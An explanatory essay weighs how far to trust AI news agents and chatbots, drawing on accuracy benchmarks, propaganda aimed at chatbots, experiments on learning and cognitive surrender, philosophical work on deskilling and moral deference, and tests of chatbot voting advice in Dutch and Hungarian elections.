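If one false claim is enough to fail an answer, a third of answers can fail even when 98% of their claims are true. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* overlooks this. It says a publication that gets 2% of its facts wrong isn't worth reading, and compares that rate with the EBU's finding that 20% of AI answers had major accuracy problems. If each of those answers contained ten facts, errors in about 2% of the facts would have been enough to spoil 20% of the answers. The chatbots might therefore have been about as inaccurate as that publication, rather than ten times worse.

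The test results are more consistent on how much the choice of chatbot matters. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, describes a larger benchmark of 12,542 answers about the news. It reports factual errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. AI judges marked the answers and agreed with human experts 86% of the time, so these rates could be off by several points. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* notes that Forum AI built the judge itself, and that its chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta. But ChatGPT also did best when de la Fuente and colleagues tested it, and IFPG found that Claude and Copilot made three-quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that IFPG had partly used a developer connection on which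 some safeguards may have been off. IFPG said it had compared the two routes and got similar results.

### A briefing of ten items

None of these figures is the error rate of an item in a briefing, but they suggest a range. Suppose the tenant's agent sends her ten items each morning, and each has a 20% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are sound is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

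With a 2% error rate it is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Over 30 mornings, she would get at least one false item on about 27 in the first case and on five or six in the second. Her briefing would have no false items 59% of the time at IFPG's rate of 5.1%, and less than 1% of the time at Forum AI's rate of 40%.

Errors in a real briefing are rarely independent, because the agent may take several items from one page or misread a date that affects all of them. In the extreme case, all ten items are either true or false together. At a 20% error rate, the reader then gets a clean briefing on 80% of mornings and a completely false one on the other 20%, which still averages two false items a day. Correlation makes clean briefings more common, but it makes the bad ones much worse and harder to notice. When only one item in ten is wrong, another may contradict it, but if the agent treats last year's rent rules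 as current, its items will all agree with one another.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends telling a chatbot to look at the evidence a second time, and says the second answer is usually better. This should help with errors that appear in only some answers, like the one about the football trophy in Full Fact's test. It will help much less if the chatbot goes back to the same false page, because it may then repeat the error.

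### States and marketers who write for chatbots

Deliberate deception can also lead several chatbots to make the same mistake. In late October 2026, a video circulated in which a supposed former student accused a candidate for the US Senate of sexual misconduct. AFP's fact-checkers concluded that it was probably AI-altered and showed signs of a Russian campaign. When NewsGuard asked about the accusation, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated it, so a reader who compared their answers would have found that they agreed. After fact-checkers had published their findings, AFP asked the tools again, and they cited the fact-checks.

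Some propagandists now write mainly for machines. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in a year to influence chatbots rather than readers. Political campaigns also write material for chatbots to pick up and repeat, which is called generative engine optimisation. Both are more or less what Lanier meant by counter-agent agencies. An adviser at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may simply reflect "who worked hardest to get into it".

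It is less clear how much this changes the answers. In Forum AI's benchmark, 15% of answers cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state, and 35% of answers on foreign policy did. More than 45% cited a commercial source. Claude and Grok cited an online ammunition shop when asked about liberals' views on gun regulation. But an answer can cite a source without endorsing it. In NPR's test, ChatGPT traced the numbers for a Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media to warn the user about them. AI answers also cited state outlets about as often as search engines linked to them. But Claude's failed answers drew on such outlets more often than its successful ones.

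Propaganda seems to work best where there is little else to read. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. In the tenant's city, for example, only a two-person site covers the council, so a property company could become the main source on rent caps by publishing a page of "housing news" every week. Publishers who block AI companies' software have good reasons, but they leave it with a larger share of material from people who would never block it.

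A daily briefing makes this worse because it delivers a story on the first morning, before anyone has had time to check it. The tenant could tell her agent to hold back accusations against named people until a second newsroom has independently confirmed them. She would get some true stories a day or two late, but that would seldom matter to her.

Governments can also influence chatbots through the press they control at home. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders when the researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Readers in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey who ask chatbots which sources to believe want a judgement independent of the local press, but if they ask in their own language, the local press may have helped to shape the answer.

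### A perfect source, a good newspaper or the reader's real alternative

Whether a 5% error rate is acceptable depends on what the agent is compared with. The EBU's journalists checked each answer against the facts as they stood that day, but nobody checked the broadcasters' own bulletins in the same way, so the test in effect compared the assistants with a perfect source. This helps find faults that developers should fix, but newspapers also make errors, and a reader who held every source to this standard would have to give them up too.

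A good newspaper is a fairer comparison, though newspapers make more mistakes than their readers tend to think. In 2005 the journalism researcher Scott Maier reported on a survey of sources for stories in 14 American newspapers. The sources found at least one error in 61% of the stories, though some of their complaints were about emphasis rather than facts. That figure can't be compared with the chatbots' scores, because sources know things about a story that outside markers don't.

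The EBU report defends newsrooms partly on the grounds that, although they all make errors, they have procedures for admitting and correcting them. Maier's later work weakens this argument, since he found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories with factual errors. But a reader can complain to an editor, and a correction reaches other people. Someone who read in a DeepSeek answer on 15 September that Starmer was still prime minister probably never received a correction, even if everyone who asked on the 16th got the right answer.

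By this standard, the tenant shouldn't cancel a good local paper just because she has an agent. She can still use the agent for what the paper doesn't print, such as the agenda of a planning subcommittee. Letting it summarise articles she can open is also easier to defend than letting it decide which outlets to believe, because assistants have often cited sources that don't support their claims.

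But a reader's own decision depends on what she would otherwise have done. The courier who finds politics depressing might otherwise read nothing. If he reads ten items a morning with a 5% error rate, on average 9.5 are true and 0.5 are false. Reading nothing would be better for him only if one false item did more harm than 19 true ones did good. At a 20% error rate, a false item would need to do more harm than four true ones did good, which is easier to imagine. For someone who would otherwise have used a search engine, NPR's evidence suggests that a chatbot is no worse on foreign propaganda. But most people who use chatbots for news already follow it closely, so their alternative is usually better than reading nothing.

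Whether a chatbot is worth asking can depend on the question. A voter who wants to know what a candidate thinks about housing might do well to ask one, because the alternative is to spend an hour reading campaign websites. If she wants the deadline for a postal ballot, the election office's own page is a better source than even a chatbot with a 2% error rate, because checking the page takes two minutes and it is almost always right.

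This standard is flawed because the agent can make it easier to meet. After five years of briefings, the tenant may have forgotten which sites cover the council, and the two-person site may have closed for lack of visitors. If she then asks what she would do without the agent, the answer may be "nothing", and the agent will look excellent. She should compare it with what she would be doing if she had never had one.

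### Clifford's shipowner and the busy reader

Suppose the tenant believes a false item anyway. In his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford set out the strictest well-known view of when that is her fault. He imagines a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, and the owner knows an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has survived many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board, until he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance.

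Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths despite his sincerity, because he got his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since whether he had a right to his belief depends on how he came by it. Clifford concludes that it is always wrong, for anyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He says that a person too busy to study a question "should have no time to believe."

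A duty to check everything would in practice rule out delegating the news. The EBU's journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. At that rate, the tenant would need days to verify a ten-item briefing, and she would do better to read the council's minutes herself.

Clifford didn't demand that, however. Later in the essay he says that someone who knows no chemistry may take a chemist's word about how to make a substance, unless he knows something against the chemist's character or judgement. He needs grounds for trusting the chemist on chemistry. The tenant can have such grounds from published tests and the agent's track record with her. William James raised another difficulty for Clifford in 1896. He argued that avoiding error and gaining truth are different aims, and that a person who cares only about avoiding error will miss a great deal. If the tenant believes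 nothing in her briefing, she avoids its errors but also misses the notice about the flats.

So she isn't to blame just because an item she believed turned out to be false. The shipowner had a specific reason for doubt and talked himself out of it. She would be doing the same if she explained away a letter from her landlord that contradicted the briefing. Without such a warning, she is more like one of his passengers. The companies are also partly to blame, because their chatbots give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. In the EBU study, assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of the questions.

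Acting on an item calls for more care than believing it. As a rough rule, she should check first if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the item is wrong, L is what she would lose by acting on it, and c is the cost of checking. If there is a 5% chance that the agent has the wrong closing date for the subsidised flats, and a missed application would cost her £2,000, the left side is £100. Opening the council's page costs her two minutes. With a football score, L is close to zero and she needn't bother.

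Forum AI found a real case of this kind, in which Gemini gave 3 November, election day, as the last date to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania. The deadline was a week earlier. A voter who relied on this answer would have lost her postal vote. Google would be at fault for the answer, but she would share the blame if she knew that chatbots get deadlines wrong and skipped a two-minute check. By Clifford's reasoning, she would have been just as careless if the date had been right.

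The tenant is hardest to excuse when she repeats an item to others. In Clifford's second example, agitators on an island publicly accuse a religious group of stealing children from their guardians. An inquiry clears the group and shows that the accusers could easily have discovered the truth. The shipowner could have inspected his own ship, but people who hear an accusation from a friend usually can't see the evidence for it. If the tenant tells two colleagues that a councillor took money from a developer, they have only her word for it, and someone who later hears the story from both of them may think it has two sources.

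She can reduce the risk by saying that the story came from an AI agent and that she hasn't checked it. With a link, this is a decent precaution for ordinary news, though few people will click on it. It isn't enough for an accusation against a named person, which does damage even if everyone repeats it with a disclaimer. She should read the original report before repeating an accusation, or keep it to herself. If she has already repeated one that turns out to be false, she owes her colleagues a correction, since the agent has no record of whom she told.

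## Experiments comparing AI answers with searching for oneself

An error-free briefing could still leave the tenant worse off than if she had looked for the news herself, because people may learn less from a ready-made answer. Since 2025, researchers have published experiments that test this by randomly assigning people to use an AI system or a search engine. Some found that the AI users learned less and others found no difference, largely because they measured different things.

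### Advice for a friend with a vegetable garden

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They researched this with either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice.

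Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things than people who searched for themselves. They also put less thought into the advice they wrote and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more similar from person to person.

To test whether ChatGPT had simply given participants worse information than the websites did, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary still produced shallower knowledge. The difference also appeared when another experiment compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overview, so the choice of company can't explain it. Adding live web links to the summaries didn't remove the difference, which suggests that links alone won't give readers of a briefing the depth of knowledge they would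 get from doing the research themselves.

Yun's explanation, in an announcement from his university, NMSU, is that a search engine makes people ask questions, compare sources and combine the results, whereas an AI system gives them a single summary.

Most of these measures are weak evidence alone, because people are poor judges of how much they have learned and short advice can be good advice. The best evidence comes from 1,501 people who rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the raters found the advice based on AI answers less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

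Hedrih doesn't give the size of any of these differences, and with samples this large even a small difference can be statistically significant. He describes no test of what people knew, either immediately or a month later. Participants also earned the same however good their advice was, so they had little reason to make an effort that the AI system had made unnecessary. Gardening is a practical skill, whereas the tenant mostly wants to know what happened. Her situation is more like the participants' when she tries to explain the rent cap to a colleague.

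### Political knowledge after twenty minutes of research

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Most of them were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four subjects with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

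Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among people who searched. Agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 points among chatbot users and 0.10 among searchers. These changes are small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically reliable. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the searchers about 20.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increase political knowledge to the same extent as search, which is slightly more than their data show. They had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05, on the scale of their statistical model, as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. To show that the two methods were equivalent, the whole interval would have to fall within the negligible range. It extends past both ends, so chatbots could have been somewhat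 worse than search or noticeably better. For comparison, researching a subject had an average effect of 0.26 on the same scale.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed how much true or false information people came to believe, compared with ordinary GPT-4o. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a daily briefing that leans the same way for a year.

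The participants rated the statements again as soon as they finished their research, so the experiment didn't measure what they remembered later. They also didn't have to explain anything. The study didn't cover the newest chatbots, which usually search the web, so it tested how people learn about long-running issues rather than recent events such as this week's council meeting. One of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes one of the chatbots.

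Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in two American survey experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google. They also report that engaging directly with ChatGPT improved comprehension compared with using Google. If only some of the people assigned to ChatGPT engaged with it directly, they may have been more motivated than the rest, which could explain the improvement.

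These results don't contradict those of Melumad and Yun, because a person can form accurate beliefs by using a chatbot and still have less to say about the subject than someone who spent time comparing websites.

### When people accept a wrong answer

These experiments don't show how often people notice when a chatbot is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with a chatbot they had secretly instructed to give wrong answers some of the time. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool one limited task and keeps control of the reasoning.

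The researchers used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o if they wished. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

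People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates the harm, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, no doubt often by falling for the same tempting answer. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while people with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong.

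These figures also show how reliable the chatbot had to be to help. If it gives the right answer a share r of the time, access to it improves accuracy when

0.710r + 0.315(1 − r) > 0.458

which means that r must be above about 0.36. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time made people more accurate on average. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be reasonable when the system is better than the person. But confidence rose too, from 65% to 77%, and it didn't fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

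Limiting people to thirty seconds per puzzle made them less accurate but didn't change the pattern. Money and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others. They were also more accurate without the chatbot, getting 64.2% of answers right, so by the same calculation it now had to be right about 53% of the time to help them. People can apparently scrutinise an AI answer when they have a reason to. The tenant has a reason when her rent is at stake, but she doesn't find out whether the answer was right until her landlord writes to her months later.

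Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments demonstrated the phenomenon cleanly but did not fully capture everyday use. News differs from puzzles because thinking harder can solve the bat-and-ball problem but can't reveal how a council voted. The tenant can look the vote up instead of believing her agent, an option the participants didn't have.

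She could also admit that she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* reports that people are less willing to admit this when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy. This may matter more for news than the puzzles do, since someone who knows she doesn't know how the council voted will probably check before acting.

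### Nobody has followed news readers for long enough

None of these experiments tracked people over months, so they can't show what a daily briefing does to someone who reads it for a year. Luettgau and colleagues call field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes and behaviour "extremely sparse". *The calculator analogy*, a paper on the virtues people need to use language models well, notes that no longitudinal studies of the models' long-term effects exist yet. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied how people who use language models browse the web outside the laboratory, but not what they learn.

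The closest evidence comes from other activities and is mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning (2026)* found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they kept. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who used AI to help with endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. However, *The calculator analogy* describes four large reviews of earlier studies, all published in 2025, which associate language models with moderate to large gains in students' achievement and learning. One of the four found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy. The gains may not carry over to news, because students have teachers and exams, while nobody tests what the tenant knows about housing policy.

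A useful study would randomly give some people a news agent for six months and leave others with their usual sources. It would then take the agents away and ask everyone to find out what a council had decided, judge an unfamiliar website and explain a story that neither group had seen. The agents would be removed before testing because the concern is how well people do these tasks without help.

### Two tenants with the same true beliefs

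Suppose two tenants both correctly believe that the council has capped rent rises at 3%, that new buildings are exempt and that the vote was seven to five. The first read this in her briefing. The second followed the dispute and knows that two councillors voted for the cap only after the council exempted new flats, because they feared a full cap would stop developers from building. On a test like the one Luettgau and colleagues used, the two tenants would score the same. But if someone proposes to end the exemption next year, only the second will see that the cap could lose its majority.

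The second tenant has understanding, which means grasping why something is so. People who understand a fact can explain it, say what would have happened if things had been different, and deal with cases nobody has told them about. Understanding also helps them catch mistakes. If a briefing reported that developers had campaigned against the exemption, the second tenant would be suspicious, but the first would have no reason to be.

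The first tenant could ask her agent why new buildings are exempt, and many people who use AI for news do ask follow-up questions. The agent might give an excellent answer, but she has to realise there is something to ask, and she could read the explanation without understanding it. The advice experiments suggest that people do less with the facts when somebody else has already put them together. If the agent also makes her more confident, as the chatbot did for people solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles, she may think she understands the cap when she can only repeat what she read about it.

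For much of the news, correct beliefs are enough. A voter who knows when the polls close doesn't need to understand why the law sets that hour, and the courier needed only to know that his van would cost £10 a day. As Hardwig argued about experts, nobody has time to understand everything that affects them.

Correct beliefs alone are less useful when a citizen has to judge those in power. If rents keep rising, a tenant can't tell whether to blame the council, the landlords or interest rates unless she knows something about what causes rents to rise. She could follow the recommendation of a tenants' union that shares her interests, and many sensible voters do something similar. But then somebody in the union needs to understand housing policy, and she needs some idea of whether the union is still reliable. She could reasonably aim to understand the few subjects on which she votes, argues or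 tries to persuade others, and settle for correct beliefs about the rest. This leaves open whether moral questions require more of her.

### The deskilling argument

The fear that news agents will make people less able to think for themselves combines several claims:

1. Following the news for oneself exercises skills, such as asking a good question, comparing sources and noticing what is missing.
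2. People who give this work to an AI agent practise those skills less.
3. Skills that people stop practising decline.
4. People without those skills have less control over what they believe.
5. They have good reason to want that control, so they have a reason not to give the work away.

In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) uses "epistemic agency" to mean the control people have over their beliefs, including how they form and revise them. He thinks it matters because people can hardly be responsible for beliefs they had no part in forming, and because their beliefs affect how they treat others.

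Coeckelbergh's example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and believes that white people are superior. She later learns there is no scientific evidence for this. AI could make it harder for her to change her mind in three ways. Somebody might use it to target her with propaganda. It might surround her with people who share her belief, without anyone intending this. Or it might keep offering her statistics, such as a correlation between skin colour and success, without explaining the cause. Claire is still free to change her mind in all three cases. Coeckelbergh compares her to a supermarket shopper who can buy anything but will probably buy the products placed at eye level.

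This can happen even if Claire has lost no skill, and the same is true of a tenant who believes that new building always pushes rents up. If the tenant's agent has detected that she skips articles that disagree with her, she may never see the evidence against her view, however good she is at weighing it. A news agent can therefore reduce her control over her beliefs from the first week, long before she is out of practice.

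Marchal and colleagues distinguish this narrow sense of epistemic agency, which concerns a person's own beliefs, from a broader one that includes adding to what a community knows. The tenant exercises the broader kind when she tells a reporter that her landlord has ignored the cap. An agent could help her find the right reporter, even if it also makes her a lazier reader.

The experiments support the claim that people who use AI practise less. Participants who used AI in Melumad and Yun's studies spent less time learning and put less thought into using what they had learned. In Shaw and Nave's studies, many participants accepted answers they could have checked by thinking. The experiments don't show that skills then decline, because nobody tested the participants again after months of relying on AI. A decline is plausible given the results for doctors and maths students, but they had trained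 for the tasks they gave up, whereas many news readers have never compared sources carefully.

How fast the skills fade also matters, as does how long they take to recover. Losing them would do the tenant little harm if she could recover them in a week of reading newspapers, but if it took a year, she would be stuck with her agent just when she had found a reason to leave it.

### Calculators, notebooks and the time people save

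The most familiar reply is that tools have always taken over mental work, and people have usually been better for it. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that writing and arithmetic aids often reorganised how people thought rather than weakening their minds. They see the danger as "unstructured delegation", in which an AI system takes over evaluation and nobody works out what the person should do instead, rather than deskilling as such. They suggest requiring such systems to justify what they report, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

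*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* explains why the calculator is a poor precedent for relying on language models. Many people may now be worse at mental arithmetic, but a calculator follows exact rules that anyone can look up. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its users often can't see what its answer is based on. A calculator also doesn't judge which sums are worth doing. This objection applies much more to an agent that chooses the tenant's news than to one that fetches the council's minutes and leaves the reasoning to her.

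A bolder reply is that the tool can become part of the person's mind, so the person loses nothing by relying on it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is good, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

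Clark and Chalmers don't say this about every tool. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is a constant in his life, he can consult it easily, and he automatically accepts what it says. Each entry is also there because he accepted it at some earlier time, though they weren't sure this last condition was necessary.

A news agent meets some of these conditions. By the ninetieth morning it is a constant in the tenant's life and available on her phone, and she may well accept what it tells her automatically. But she has never accepted today's news before, because she hasn't heard it yet, so the briefing is more like a letter from someone else than like Otto's notebook. The instructions she has written for her agent are closer to the notebook, and so is an archive of articles she has read and saved. Clark and Chalmers thought that even a waiter could hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about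 their favourite meals, and an agent that remembers which subjects she cares about does something similar.

If the last condition isn't necessary, the agent may qualify as part of the tenant's mind, but this would do little to reassure anyone worried about deskilling. She would have to accept its reports without question, which is exactly what the critics fear. Unlike Otto's notebook, the agent can also change overnight. If it were part of her mind, a company that replaced the model or favoured an advertiser would be tampering with her thinking, and she would have a stronger complaint than if it had merely sent her a bad newspaper. Calling a tool part of someone's mind also doesn't make her less dependent on it, just as Otto is in serious trouble if he loses his notebook.

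A remaining reply is that people can spend the time they save on harder questions. Luettgau and colleagues found a saving of only about two minutes in twenty, though an agent that replaces half an hour of reading each morning would save far more. Melumad and Yun's participants didn't put the time they saved into better advice, but they were strangers earning a fixed payment. The tenant might do better. If her agent handles the permits and committee agendas and she spends the half hour she gains on one long article about why rents rise, she will probably understand more than when she skimmed everything herself. Spending it on email may also be a good use of her time, but then she can't use this reply to show that her understanding of the news hasn't suffered.

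The deskilling argument also applies more strongly to some people than to others. If the courier never followed the news, he has no skill to lose. A journalist who retires at 65 and gets an agent has decades of practice behind her. The person with the most at stake may be a 16-year-old who gets all her news from an agent and has never compared two reports of the same event. She never learned the skill, so she can't notice it declining, and she won't know what to look for if the agent starts to leave things out.

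## Google Morals and voting advice from chatbots

Correct beliefs are enough for much of the news, but many philosophers think moral questions demand more. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) says he relies on Google Maps to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines Google Morals, an app that gives the right answer to any moral question. Someone torn between a tasty steak and the suffering of animals could ask the app and do as it says. Howell thinks there is something wrong with living this way, even if the app is reliable. Other philosophers feel the same about moral deference in general, and *A plea for moral deference* lists some of their words for it: "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

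Howell doesn't object to advice itself. Someone who takes advice and comes to see the reasons for it is no longer deferring, because her belief now rests on those reasons. He also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. It seems fine to defer to a biologist who says eating meat is wrong if she knows more about what animals feel, since that is really deference about biology. It is a bit more troubling to ask a priest who shares one's values how to weigh honesty against respect for one's parents. The worst case is to adopt a basic value one never held simply because the priest holds it.

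If the tenant asks her AI agent whether the rent cap is just, she may only need a forecast of how many flats developers will build under it. She may care about both tenants and small landlords but not know how to weigh their interests. Or she may have no view about what landlords and tenants owe each other, and adopt the agent's view.

### Why a true answer might not be enough

Sarah McGrath named the problem in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). She calls moral deference pure when we defer to someone whose better judgment doesn't come from knowing more nonmoral facts. If there are moral truths, and some people know them better than others, relying on those people should be no stranger than relying on a chemist about chemistry. Anyone who finds it stranger has to explain why or doubt that there are such truths.

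One explanation is that nobody can tell who the moral experts are. The tenant can check her agent's claims about rents against her landlord's next letter, but no letter will show her that the cap was unjust. Howell replies that people could test an adviser on moral questions they can judge and then rely on it for harder ones, and that they already trust physicists whose records they can't assess. He also describes a man with amnesia. If the man learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again. If he learns that he used to believe abortion was wrong, but no longer has the values behind that belief, it seems odd for him to readopt it. This seems odd even if he doesn't suspect his former self of lying or incompetence, so doubts about the source can't be the whole explanation. They are still a good reason to be wary of real chatbots, because we can't assume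 they are reliable, as Howell does with Google Morals.

Alison Hills's explanation is that deference can give people moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Understanding a moral claim, like understanding an ordinary fact, lets people explain it and apply it to new cases. A tenant who has only read that the rent cap is fair may not know whether a cap on shop rents would be fair too. She also can't justify her view to a landlord who will lose money under the cap.

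Howell thinks this is correct but incomplete, and tests it with two characters. Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly and can explain any conclusion, but he has no moral intuitions, so he gets his starting points from Google Morals. Ursula is poor at explaining herself but reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel may lack, even though only Urkel has the understanding.

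His own explanation is based on virtue. A generous person is disposed to give, feels glad to do so, and believes that one should, and each of these strengthens the others. A belief copied from an app comes without the disposition or the feeling. Someone can learn from Google Morals that strangers' needs matter as much as her own and still not care about strangers. She is also less likely to notice when the new belief conflicts with her other beliefs. Needing to ask can itself be a bad sign, because a person who has to look up whether suffering is bad lacks more than information, unlike a person who looks up the way to Boston.

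This account works best for people who lack the right feelings. It applies less well to a tenant who is upset about her evicted neighbour, worries about the retired couple who let out one flat, and asks how to balance the two concerns. She already cares about everyone she should. Most moral questions in the news are like hers, and for them Hills's account gives the better reason for caution. If a chatbot gives her only a verdict, she won't know what to think when the council changes the terms.

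### The case for deferring anyway

Paulina Sliwa (*In Defense of Moral Testimony*, 2012) points out that people ask one another for moral advice all the time. A manager who is fond of an employee might ask a colleague whether she is letting him off too lightly. She knows her judgement may be biased, so asking is the conscientious thing to do. Sliwa thinks that when deference does look bad, the fault is usually something other than the deference itself. For example, someone who looks up whether suffering is bad should already have known that it is.

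In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch admits that moral deference is fishy but argues that people should often defer anyway, because doing so can reduce the risk of wronging others. Suppose someone has ten decisions to make, each of which could wrong somebody if she makes a mistake. She judges such cases correctly 70% of the time, and she has good evidence that a friend does so 90% of the time. She should expect to wrong people three times if she relies on her own judgement, but only once if she defers to her friend. Deferring may leave her with less understanding and practice, but Enoch thinks it would be self-indulgent to wrong people two more times for the sake of her own moral development.

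Howell can accept nearly all of this. He claims that the person who defers lacks something, but he allows that deferring may almost always be right when not deferring would seriously risk acting wrongly. The disagreement is partly about how often people defer. One of his characters, Gary, distrusts his own intuitions and looks up every moral question he meets. A single deferral does Gary little harm, but a lifetime of them leaves him with a character that hardly affects what he does.

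A news agent that comments on events could make its user more like Gary, because it gives her verdicts every morning. Enoch's argument gives her little reason to accept them, since it applies when she has to act and could wrong someone, and she rarely has to act on a news story right away. She can stay undecided about the rent cap for months without harming anybody. An election is different, because she has to decide by a certain day and the result affects other people. But Enoch's argument also requires evidence that the adviser judges better than she does.

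### The Dutch test of October 2025

Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, one in ten Dutch citizens said they planned to use chatbots for voting advice (Erikson, 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*). The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested how good that advice was. According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), the authority prepared 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, a French chatbot, for voting advice based on them. It then compared the answers with the results of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that ask voters about 30 political questions and show which parties are closest to their answers.

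Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives their shares as 30% and 25%. One chatbot put one of these two parties first in over 80% of cases. Four other parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

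Some concentration would be natural if the profiles had reflected how many people support each party, since the two favoured parties were leading the forecasts. But every party had the same number of profiles. Erikson counts 15 parties, so an accurate adviser would have put these two first in roughly

2 / 15 ≈ 13%

of cases. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that one party on each side had absorbed the votes in its corner. He thought the chatbots had placed a voter on the left or right and then named the party that seemed a safe choice.

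The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice because nobody can check how the chatbots produce it. It asked the companies to prevent this use and argued that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the EU's strict requirements for high-risk AI.

The authority says that StemWijzer and Kieskompas don't give voting advice but only show where the parties stand. The difference is small, since a list with one party at the top looks a lot like advice. People also chose the 30 questions, and other questions might have produced a different list. The better argument for the voting aids is that a voter can see the questions and compare her answers with each party's. If the result surprises her, she can find out which answers caused it.

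### Elections in 2026

Later tests found similar mismatches. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini before the Hungarian election of 2026. Its researchers wrote five profiles, each of which copied one party's positions exactly, and submitted each profile ten times with two different questions. The preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), covers the two main parties, the governing Fidesz and the opposition Tisza, which won the election with a two-thirds majority. When asked for voting advice, Gemini matched the Fidesz profile to its party all ten times and the Tisza profile once. ChatGPT never recommended Tisza for the Tisza profile, and half the time it suggested a small party that was unlikely to enter parliament.

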